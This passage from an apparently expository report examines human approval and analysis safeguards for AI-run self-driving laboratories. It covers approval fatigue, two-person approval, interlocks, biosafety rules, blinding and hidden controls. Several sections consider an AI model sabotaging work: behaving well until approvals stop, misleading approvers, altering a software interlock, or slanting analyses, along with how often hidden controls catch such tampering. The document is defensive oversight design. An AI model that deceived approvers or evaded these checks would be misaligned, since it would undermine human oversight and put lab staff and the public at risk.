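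Expertise seems to offer some protection, but automation can erode it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task often makes people more important to it, because they are left to handle the rare, serious failures. But they also lose the practice that would prepare them for those failures. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) apply this argument to self-driving laboratories in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*. They worry most about young scientists, who may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong or when to doubt an automated result.

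The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how much skill is lost, but its argument fits protocol approval well. It took a human operator to find the settled dye in the VERID test, and someone who had only ever approved dilutions on a screen might not have thought of it. Laboratories can preserve some of this knowledge by having approvers regularly do experiments by hand, as Ginkgo's staff did when they re-ran the best recipes in small tubes.

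### Possible remedies

The most promising remedy is probably to ask for fewer, weightier approvals. The Ginkgo campaign could have required six approvals (one per round), 480 (one per plate) or about 28,000 (one per recipe). The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would have stopped reading long before the end of 28,000 requests. Too many requests also lead people to avoid the control altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for a type of command.

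Reducing the number of requests can also make problems less rare among those that remain. If the approver in the earlier example sees only the changes that the AI reviewer flags, the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 4.3%. This should help, although targets appeared 2–5% of the time in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, and people were still biased towards deciding that no target was present. The approver also never sees the harmful changes that the reviewer missed, so there is good reason to keep requiring a signature for new materials and exceeded limits even when the reviewer flags nothing.

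Weightier requests also have a drawback, because one signature for a whole round covers so many experiments that the approver may not be able to picture what could go wrong. It makes sense to group experiments that share the same risks and request approval separately for any that don't. In the coating campaign, one approval could cover a hundred different recipes at 5 ml, but the first 50 ml batch should have its own.

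Before seeing the reviewer's verdict, the approver could write down what the experiment is likely to do and what might go wrong. This gives the approver an independent view to compare with the AI's. The aneurysm study gives this idea some support, because inexperienced readers judged the misleading scans better without the AI markings, but it did not test written predictions. The question should require a specific answer, such as "How hot will the 50 ml batch get?", because an approver can easily answer "Any concerns?" with "none" and never think about heat. An approver who cannot answer also learns something useful. Since this takes extra time, it is best kept for approvals where a mistake could hurt someone or undermine the whole campaign.

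Rotating approvers might help with fatigue, since testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse as their sessions went on. But even early in a session they caught only about one dangerous command in six, so rotation alone would not have solved the problem. A new approver also knows less about the campaign and may miss a gradual change, such as ten small increases in temperature. A reasonable compromise is to limit how many requests one person handles in a sitting but keep the same few people throughout the campaign.

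Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a larger bias towards seeing nothing. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there. An approver who is told "run completed normally" after every signature gets much the same feedback. Feedback after a whole block of decisions had no reliable effect on the bias, but all the evidence on block feedback came from one publication.

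Feedback works better when people see more problems. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. A laboratory could copy this by giving approvers a short practice set, with errors planted in half of the protocols, before they review real ones. It should accept that approvers will then question more good protocols, and track how often they do.

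The evidence on slowing people down is mixed. Forced delays did not help in the tests by Wolfe and colleagues, but Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which delays reduced the shift in criterion. Some misses happen because people answer too quickly, and people catch some of these if they can correct their last answer. A short wait between the signature and the start of the run would give an approver the chance to withdraw the signature. This would add little delay if the robots are busy anyway.

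### How much should people approve?

Researchers disagree about how many decisions should need a person. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks thinks AutoDNA leaves people out too much. "It's really important to have the human in the loop," he told *Nature*, as Turner reports. He worries that someone could set up the operation and then be unable to keep track of it. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit steps for human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

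Lucks and Chen broadly agree that people should have more control than AutoDNA gave them, but they leave open which steps should need authorisation. AutoDNA took 9,365 hardware steps to store the Stephen Hawking quotation. Approving each one would take 26 hours at ten seconds a step, and the approver would probably stop paying attention within the first hour. Lucks does not ask for this, but "in the loop" could mean anything from approving every movement to approving the experiment once.

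Le Cong of Stanford University, a co-founder of the laboratory AI system LabOS, told the biotechnology news magazine GEN that people should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles routine execution. He also recommends telling the AI that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". The rule is sensible, but instructing the model to follow it is weak enforcement, because the model then decides which of its own actions the protocol covers. The executor should enforce the rule by refusing to run any action outside the signed protocol.

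Cong compares this division of work to a self-driving car, where a person chooses the destination and the car drives. He cites a 68% lower crash rate per mile for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The comparison is weaker for laboratories because people notice and count crashes, but a false finding can go unnoticed for years, so no similar figure exists to justify the same trust in an AI executor. The amount of human attention that routine execution needs also depends on the materials. Pipetting a pathogen needs far more than pipetting coloured water, even though the movements are the same.

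Another widely held view is that people cannot approve every action by an AI agent, so approval points should depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents takes this approach, calling for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. A laboratory could adopt all four criteria with little change. For example, adding a pathogen to a well is irreversible, while moving a plate to the next instrument usually is not.

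This seems the best position, partly because it fits the evidence on attention. It would still satisfy much of what Lucks wants if people could follow the experiment and pause it between approvals. Its main weakness is that somebody has to judge the risk beforehand and may mistake a dangerous step for a routine one. The 50 ml coating batch changed only the volume, so a laboratory that ranked volume changes as low risk would never have shown it to an approver.

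Some supporters of risk-based approval would also relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable when the concern is mistakes, because a thousand good runs are evidence that the next one will go well. They are much weaker evidence against sabotage, since a model that intended to deceive could behave well until the approvals stopped. A laboratory should therefore reduce approvals for reversible steps when an agent has a good record, but still require a signature for irreversible ones.

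## Two-person approval for hazardous steps

Some irreversible steps are too dangerous to depend on one person's approval, because that person may be tired, mistaken, or too eager for the result to refuse. Under two-person approval, a step cannot run until two authorised people have each approved it. The best-known example comes from nuclear weapons.

### The rule in a missile silo

Launching American Minuteman missiles takes four people. Two officers in a launch control centre compare the code in the launch order with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. Each also has a launch key, and they must turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control centre has to do the same.

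US Air Force policy requires both people to know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other, because separate keys would achieve little if one officer simply copied the other. A laboratory that asks whoever is nearby to countersign a request ignores this part of the rule. A colleague who does not understand the chemistry cannot properly check the request.

Nuclear launch officers confirm that an order is genuine, but they do not judge whether it is wise. The American president can order a launch alone, and the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Two laboratory approvers can end up in the same position if they check only that a request is complete and comes from the right project.

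### Presence, sequence and independence

"Two people" can mean several different arrangements, which protect against different things.

| Arrangement | Laboratory example | Helps against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people present | Two chemists stay in the room during a risky reaction | An injury to someone working alone; unseen tampering by one person | A mistake that neither understands |
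| Two people in sequence | One person weighs a powder and another verifies the weight | Slips and skipped steps | A wrong answer that the second person has already heard |
| Two people deciding independently | Two approvers judge a request without seeing each other's verdict | Deference, pressure, and one careless or dishonest approver | Information missing from the request; collusion |

In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Many authorities and airlines then required two crew members in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant had to enter whenever a pilot left. The attendant could open the door or raise the alarm, but could rarely have judged whether the remaining pilot's settings were right. German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017.

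Whether two approvers are independent depends on what each of them knows, not on when they decide. Two people at the same bench often aren't independent, even though approvers who decide a day apart can be. All three arrangements are also weaker against a model than against a person acting alone, because a model that writes the request can mislead both approvers with the same sentence.

### Double checking in hospitals

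The best evidence on double checking comes from medicine, where a second nurse often checks a drug before the first one gives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 relevant studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double checking changed the amount of harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether the second check was independent or "primed", meaning the first nurse had told the second what to expect.

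Independent checks are very rare. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses and explained step by step how to do one.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

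Errors were about as common with a check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and ward conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is evidence against primed checking, but only 36 doses were checked independently, too few to judge that method.

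The check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses may have paid more attention when they had their own reason to ask for a check, or the doses they chose to check may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

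Simulations can reveal what happens during a check, because researchers know where the errors are. In one randomised trial, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who did not have to. The groups were too small to settle whether double-checking helped, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and did not recognise the error. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

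*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why staff skip checks or do them badly. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Zhao and colleagues also note that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Some reminders, training and barcode systems improved compliance, though the evaluations were limited. The review recommends defining independent checks clearly and requiring them mainly in higher-risk situations.

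Specialists disagree about how much confidence this evidence allows. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The researchers in Sydney replied that the evidence was too weak to show that even judicious checking was worth the effort, and called for a large randomised trial.

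*Medical error in neonatal units* provides only weak evidence that checking everything is safer than checking selectively. It surveyed Italian units and found that those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked all drugs. But units that did no such checks did not differ reliably from units that checked all drugs. If selective checking had caused the errors, units with no checks should have done at least as badly. The units more likely differed in how well they noticed or reported their errors.

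Checking a dose against a chart is a better-defined task than judging a new protocol, so we cannot use these figures to predict how often two approvers would miss a fault. The evidence still suggests that a laboratory should reserve two-person approval for a few steps and make sure the second decision is independent. Laboratories can use software to withhold the first approver's verdict from the second, whereas a busy ward cannot easily stop one nurse from telling another what to look for.

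### Choosing the hazardous steps

A list of dangerous materials is a useful start, but it is not enough to identify hazardous steps because quantity also matters. Five millilitres of a solvent may be routine, while five litres could start a serious fire. A better definition of a hazardous step considers the worst credible consequence and whether anyone could stop or undo the step before the harm occurred. The following scheme is a suggestion.

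| Worst credible consequence | Can be stopped or undone in time | Cannot be stopped or undone in time |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wasted plate | Covered by the campaign's approval | Reviewer checks it; one approver if the loss is expensive |
| Serious, such as an injury, a fire or an escape of hazardous material | One approver, with an automatic stop | Two-person approval |

"In time" is the important part of this definition. Switching off a heater does not stop a reaction that produces its own heat. Someone can close a valve within a second of opening it, but it may already have released something that nobody can recover.

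Safety staff, not the designer, should classify the steps. If nobody can estimate a step's consequences with confidence, they should treat it as serious until somebody has tested it on a small scale. They should also recheck the category whenever an amendment changes the quantity, the equipment or the people nearby. If a campaign produces dozens of two-person requests, the laboratory should redesign it or group similar steps, since approval fatigue would affect both approvers.

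### From request to release

A laboratory could handle a hazardous step as follows:

1. Software sends one exact version of the protocol to two named approvers. One knows the subject. The other works in safety, has no role in the project and does not report to its manager.
2. The subject approver answers whether the step will behave as the protocol predicts. The safety approver answers what would happen if something failed.
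3. Each approver records a verdict and a reason. The software hides both until both are in.
4. If either approver refuses, the step does not run. A corrected protocol is a new version, and both approvers must judge it again.
5. If both approve, an interlock releases the step.
6. The approval expires after one run or at a stated time, whichever comes first.

An interlock is a device or program that prevents an action until certain conditions hold. A software interlock can block the executor from starting until the protocol's fingerprint has valid signatures from two different people. A physical interlock might be a relay that keeps a pump's power off until each approver has turned a separate key. Software is more convenient for staff who work remotely, but a model with broad access to the system might be able to change it. For the worst hazards, a relay outside the model's control is safer.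 Any one person should still be able to stop the step at any time.

The expiry matters because the conditions behind an approval can change. A step that was safe on Tuesday afternoon, with two chemists nearby and a new cooling pump, may be less safe on Saturday night.

Naming the two approvers in advance prevents a request from being decided by whichever two reviewers are most lenient. Cloud computing companies such as Amazon Web Services sell approval systems in which a set number of people from a larger team must agree, for example two out of five. This avoids delays when somebody is away, but if all five see the request, any two can approve it even if the other three have refused. A laboratory can avoid most of these delays by naming one deputy for each approver, who decides only when that approver is absent and never after a refusal.

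### A five-litre batch

Suppose the protective coating from the earlier campaign passes its strength test, and a customer asks for 5 litres. In the 5 ml experiments, the robot added the second ingredient all at once, and the mixture warmed by 12 °C. The designer keeps the recipe but has a pump add the second ingredient over one minute.

The small experiments are misleading because most of their heat escaped. A five-litre batch in a vessel of the same shape has only a tenth as much surface per millilitre. According to a separate test, the mixture would warm by 70 °C if no heat escaped. This is enough to make it boil, since the laboratory keeps it at 30 °C and its solvent boils at 80 °C.

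The subject approver, a chemist, compares how fast the mixture produces heat with how fast the vessel can remove it. Five litres of this mixture weigh about 5 kg and take 10 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C, so the reaction releases 10 × 70 = 700 kilojoules. Cold water flows through a jacket around the vessel, and the rate of cooling is:

Heat removed per second = U × A × ΔT

Here U is the heat that passes through each square metre of wall per second for each degree of temperature difference, A is the area of the wall, and ΔT is the temperature difference between the mixture and the water. If U is 200 watts per square metre per degree, A is 0.12 square metres, and the water is at 10 °C, 20 degrees cooler than the mixture, the jacket removes 200 × 0.12 × 20 = 480 watts.

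| Time taken to add the ingredient | Average heat released | Heat removed at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11,667 watts | 480 watts |
| 10 minutes | 1,167 watts | 480 watts |
| 30 minutes | 389 watts | 480 watts |

The chemist refuses the one-minute version. The designer changes the time to 30 minutes, and the chemist approves. The safety approver, who cannot see the chemist's verdict, refuses the 30-minute version because if the cooling water stopped soon after the start, the pump would keep running and the mixture could heat up to its boiling point.

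In the third version, the pump stops if the water stops flowing or the mixture reaches 40 °C. The safety approver asks whether the ingredient reacts as soon as it goes in. If it reacts slowly, it can build up in the vessel and release its heat later, even after the pump stops. The designer adds a small trial batch to measure the delay, and the trial shows almost none. Both people approve the fourth version for one run before 17:00 the same day, with staff in the building.

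The chemist's calculation was correct, but it assumed that the cooling worked. If the safety approver had seen the chemist's approval of the second version first, the calculation might have seemed to settle the matter.

### What the rules require

The closest legal model for many laboratory steps comes from drug manufacturing. *Charge-in of components*, section 211.101 of the FDA's manufacturing rules, requires one person to add each ingredient to a batch and a second person to verify it. A second person must also confirm that the quality control unit released the ingredient, that its weight or measure is correct and that its container has the right label. The FDA has a similar rule for calculating the yield of each production stage.

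If automated equipment weighs or adds the ingredient in place of a person, only one person has to verify the work. *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, section 211.68 of the same rules, allows this only if the manufacturer calibrates, inspects or checks the equipment under a written programme and a person checks that it performed the operation properly.

A self-driving laboratory could reasonably copy this allowance for routine dispensing, with a robot adding a liquid and one person verifying it. But the allowance is a poor argument for letting an AI model replace one of two approvers, because it covers carrying out an operation that somebody has already specified, whereas an approver decides whether the operation should happen. Calibrating a balance is also very different from testing whether a language model will recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

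Biosafety rules put more weight on approving a whole project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires institutions covered by its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids to register a biosafety committee and update the registration every year. A committee has at least five members, including two from outside the institution, and members may not help approve projects they work on. The committee must approve certain experiments before they begin.

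These guidelines are still the current rules, according to the NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, but the agency released a draft replacement on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules to all biohazards, strengthen the committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Under the NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), biohazards would include toxins, most genetically modified organisms and unmodified agents that cause human disease. A laboratory should therefore not assume that work is harmless just because the current guidelines don't cover it.

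A separate US policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that could make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways and seriously harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions with federal life sciences funding must assess all their life sciences research against the policy. Borderline projects can receive funding only after reviews by the institution, the government and an independent third party.

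The policy generally allows purely computational research, as Wain-Hobson explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, but it applies if the research results in a biological agent that meets its definition. Months of work may separate a design from a physical sample in a conventional laboratory, but a self-driving laboratory can produce the sample within hours, so the point at which the design goes to the robots is a natural place for two-person approval. None of these biosafety rules appears to require two people to approve each hazardous step there.

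Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, an organisation must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. The rule does not cover laboratories, but its requirements for separate verification and real authority would suit them well.

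### Safe steps in a dangerous plan

All the checks on the five-litre batch concern operational safety. None of them covers whether the customer should have the product, which for biological work is a biosecurity question. Turner takes this distinction from James Zou, a Stanford researcher in AI and biomedicine who wrote a commentary published alongside the AutoDNA paper. Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them, especially as more people gain access to automated laboratories.

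Two-person approval at each step can miss a danger that is visible only in the whole plan. Suppose two steps are each safe on their own, but their liquid wastes drain into the same bottle and must never mix. If a different pair of approvers reviews each step and sees only that step, both pairs will correctly find nothing wrong with it. Someone with a harmful purpose could exploit the same gap by dividing the work into parts that each look ordinary.

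AI agents could widen this gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a project, from planning to laboratory work. An agent can also produce many separate requests faster than a person can work out how they are connected. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that existing oversight relies on trained scientists reviewing the work, while automated laboratories are moving towards very little human involvement.

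Both approvers should approve the whole plan as well as its hazardous steps. Before the campaign starts, they should see its purpose, final product, materials and where the waste goes. Each later request should include the current plan and the running totals, so they can see whether the work has drifted from the approved plan. If an agent changes the goal or adds a new product, they should review the whole plan again. A safety approver who knows a great deal about fires may know little about biological misuse, so work with living organisms or genetic material may need a biosecurity specialist in that role.

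Even two people who see a whole campaign cannot see what the same customer has ordered from other laboratories. In addition to screening, Turner calls for controls on who can use these laboratories and good records of who authorised the work. Such records would help a laboratory connect a customer's earlier orders, but other laboratories would not have them unless they shared information. Sharing could expose trade secrets, and it might miss a customer who uses several names. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND (2026) report on biosecurity, argues for nine overlapping protections because people may find a way around any one of them.

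Turner also recommends testing the complete system to see whether its screening catches risky or prohibited experiments before they run. To test for hazards that arise only when steps are combined, a laboratory could declare two harmless dyes a forbidden combination, spread them over several requests and see whether anyone connects them. Approvers who catch every step that would overheat a vessel might still miss the combination, which would show that the laboratory's plan-level review needs more work.

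## Keeping analysis separate from design and execution

Approvers review an experiment before it runs, so they cannot prevent errors in interpreting the results. A laboratory can follow a sound, approved protocol exactly and still report a false finding if an analyst leaves out inconvenient data, changes the measure of success or misreads an instrument.

### How good data become a false finding

Suppose a company tests an additive on five painted panels and compares them with five panels without it. The panels with the additive score 52, 50, 49, 51 and 38 for strength, an average of 48. The panels without it also average 48, so the additive appears to do nothing. If the analyst drops the 38 as "probably a bad panel", the average rises to 50.5 and the additive appears to work. The panel may have been bad, but the analyst would probably not have looked for a reason to drop it if it had scored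 60.

A fair reason for dropping a reading does not depend on the result. In the Toronto dye campaign, every well received the same amount of a marker compound before measurement. Two wells showed no marker, so their samples had evidently failed to transfer. The agent was right to flag them, whatever their dye content. It also flagged a third well as a poor-quality sample. Liu and colleagues report that chemists confirmed the failures.

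Changing the measure of success can be just as misleading. In the same campaign, the reactions with hypochlorite (the active ingredient of household bleach) used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than those with potassium permanganate. An analyst who switched from measuring dye made to measuring starting material used could have made a poor reaction look excellent.

The choice of container can also affect which recipe looks best. The $422 recipe from the Ginkgo campaign had the lowest cost in small tubes, where it made 3.04 grams of protein per litre. In 96-well plates it made only 0.66 grams per litre, while another of the top six recipes made 2.00. Smith and colleagues publish both sets of figures. An analyst who reported only one container, and chose it after seeing the data, could control which recipe came out ahead.

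The more measures an analyst tries, the more likely it is that at least one will look like a success by chance. Suppose the additive does nothing and each measure has a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway. If the analyst tries ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory's findings is largely about how to interpret measurements from the A-Lab in Berkeley. The A-Lab mixes and heats powders to make materials that databases predict should exist, then checks the product with X-ray diffraction. The regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software works out which materials could have produced that pattern. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023)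 describes a closed loop in which this interpretation also determines whether the laboratory tries another recipe.

The A-Lab team originally claimed to have made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 was new. They examined the 36 the team had classed as full successes and found problems with 35, some of which had more than one.

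| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| A fit to the X-ray pattern too poor to rely on | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns whether the metal atoms are ordered. In the crystals predicted in the databases, different metal atoms each had their own fixed positions, but in many known materials the same atoms share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that five of the supposedly new materials were probably disordered compounds discovered in the 1980s.

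Substituting a different structure in the eight cases resembles changing the measure of success. The A-Lab team disclosed this in its paper, explaining that it had tried a disordered version of the target where disorder seemed to be causing a poor fit.

Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" of the data. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and gave more data to support the original identifications.

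In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "new" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one material because the training data had included it by mistake, then re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the claim is now 36 of 57 targets. Outside reviewers checked this work.

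The correction left a disagreement over partly disordered versions of a target, which the corrected paper counts as successes and Leeman and colleagues would often count as known materials. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of success, under which the predicted ordered structure must form and the compound must not have been reported before. The researchers tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together, and most did not form as predicted. Three met the strict definition. Three others had already been reported, which the researchers discovered only in a later, more thorough search of the literature.

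The A-Lab dispute involved no known dishonesty, but it shows what a separate analyst would need to do differently. A second analyst who asked the same question with the same software would probably have repeated many of the first one's errors. Leeman and colleagues warn against looking only for evidence of the target and recommend also testing whether known materials could explain the pattern. An analyst who doesn't know the target has to work out what the material is, rather than check whether it is the intended one.

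### Fixing the analysis before the run

An analysis plan should state the main measure, the reasons for excluding a reading, how to combine repeated readings, how large a difference counts as a success, and what happens if the controls fail. For the painted panels, the plan could exclude a panel only if its coating, measured before the strength test, is thinner than 90 or thicker than 110 micrometres. The panel that scored 38 would then stay in unless its coating was outside those limits.

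The planned analysis is part of the protocol, so the approver signs it with the rest of the protocol, and any later change to it is an amendment. The analyst can still explore the data in other ways but should label those results as exploratory. An unexpected pattern may be the most interesting thing in the data, and the laboratory can test it in a new experiment with its own plan.

Even a fairly exact plan leaves many choices open. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI models analyse three datasets nearly 5,000 times. Each model received one hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical method to use. On a dataset of American political surveys, some valid analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one.

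A longer checklist would help but would still miss some analysis choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their fixed list of options, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. Laboratory data usually offer fewer options than political surveys, but probably still enough to matter. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge in which researchers had limited options for analysing simulated brain scans and still reached different results.

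The safest analysis plan is therefore a finished program that the analyst writes before the run, tests on invented data and has fingerprinted with the rest of the protocol. Writing the program settles small choices that a written plan leaves open, but a mistake in the program can affect every well.

### Keeping the raw data out of reach

A fixed analysis plan is of little use if somebody can change the data before the analysis begins. The instrument should send each reading directly to storage that the designer, executor and analyst can read but not alter. Software should also compute a cryptographic hash of each file as the instrument creates it.

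The store should keep everything, including failed runs, calibrations, instrument settings and the times of each measurement. Keeping only the files that somebody considered useful is already selective exclusion. Numbering every run also helps, because an analyst who sees run 41 followed by run 43 knows to ask about run 42.

Good records also help outsiders check a finding. To re-analyse the A-Lab's results, Leeman and colleagues used a digitising program to convert the published graphs back into numbers. The program did not reliably detect the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed those points by adding two other curves. They also lacked the settings of the original measurements, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive. With the original files and their fingerprints, the two sides would have had less to dispute.

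The Toronto system is fairly close to this arrangement. Software on the instrument's computer uploads the raw files to a database, and a separate program copies the results to the agent's workspace. But the agent's software can also write to the experiment records. A stricter version would make the raw files read-only for that software and give the fingerprints to someone outside the project.

Even then, the files would preserve only what the instrument measured, so a sample swapped beforehand would still go unnoticed.

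### Hiding which sample is which

Blinding means hiding from the analyst which samples contain the additive, so that the analyst cannot easily favour them. Before the analysis, the keeper of the data replaces "additive" and "no additive" with random codes such as K7 and Q2. The analyst decides which readings to exclude, runs the planned program and locks the result before the keeper reveals what the codes mean.

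The experiment by Bertran and colleagues suggests why this is useful for AI analysts. They gave some models neutral instructions, told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and told others to look for analyses that supported it. The plausible and implausible versions produced fairly similar results. But the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that pushed hardest for confirmation.

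A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis. It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those whose instructions pushed hardest for confirmation. The instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed, so auditing catches only some slanted work. Blinding makes the work harder to slant, because an analyst who wants the additive to succeed does not know which readings to drop.

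Coded labels can fail to hide which samples contain the additive. If the additive always goes in the left half of the plate, the well positions reveal it, so the samples need random positions and the analyst should receive the readings in a different order. If the additive turns the paint blue, an analyst who sees a photograph can identify those samples despite the codes. The keeper of the codes can sometimes prevent this by sending only the measurements that the analysis needs.

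Laboratories can often blind one stage of an analysis even if they can't blind all of it. The Toronto agent needed to know the target chemical because it compared its readings with the expected masses of the product. It could still have measured the size of each peak without knowing which oxidant was in which well.

### Hidden controls

A hidden control is a well disguised as an ordinary sample, whose correct reading the laboratory already knows. It might contain a known amount of protein or a copy of a recipe that staff have measured many times. If the analyst reports a wrong value for it, the analysis contains an error.

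Suppose 5% of the wells are hidden controls and an analyst corrupts some wells at random. Each corrupted well has a 95% chance of not being a control. If the analyst corrupts 20, the chance that none of them is a control is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of touching at least one is therefore about 64%. In general, if a share c of the wells are controls and the analyst corrupts k wells:

Chance of touching at least one control = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

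| Wells corrupted | 2% controls | 5% controls | 10% controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 99% |

If 5% of wells are hidden controls, an analyst would have to alter 59 wells to have a 95% chance of altering at least one control. Hidden controls are therefore much better at revealing widespread tampering than at revealing a few altered readings.

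The formula assumes that:

- the analyst chooses wells at random and cannot recognise the controls;
- each choice leaves the share of controls among the remaining wells nearly unchanged;
- the laboratory notices every corrupted control.

The assumption about shares is harmless. For a 384-well plate with 19 controls, an exact calculation gives 65% instead of 64%.

Corrupted controls are harder to notice because measurements vary. If the laboratory notices only half of them, the 64% falls to 40%. Small changes are especially easy to miss. Suppose readings scatter by 17%, as they typically did between copies of a recipe at Ginkgo, and the laboratory flags any control that is more than 34% from its known value. It would flag about 5% of untouched controls by chance, and only about 8% of controls altered by 10%. Averaging several copies of each control would help.

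The formula's most important assumption is that the analyst chooses wells at random. A dishonest analyst who wants the additive to fail will alter the wells with the additive and leave the rest alone. If none of those wells is a control, the chance of catching the analyst is zero, whatever the formula gives. The laboratory therefore needs hidden controls in every group that somebody might want to change, including some that carry the additive's label. Blinding also helps, because an analyst who cannot tell the groups apart can do little except alter wells at random.

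Ordinary controls are no substitute for hidden ones. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 designed the plates, so it knew where the controls were. To add hidden controls, whoever keeps the data could replace the contents of a few wells after the designer submits the plate. The executor needs to know the real contents to fill the wells, but the designer and analyst should not learn them until the analysis is locked.

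### Checking the Toronto agent's interpretation

Liu and colleagues checked their agent's conclusions in several ways after the campaign, though they did not use hidden controls. The agent had found that potassium permanganate made by far the most dye. In its analysis, the best results from three weaker oxidant systems were 6.8–8.2% of the top well's. An independent analysis of the same measurements in the instrument maker's software gave 7.4–8.2%. Measurement uncertainty was about 13%, so both analyses support the conclusion that the three systems were too close to rank.

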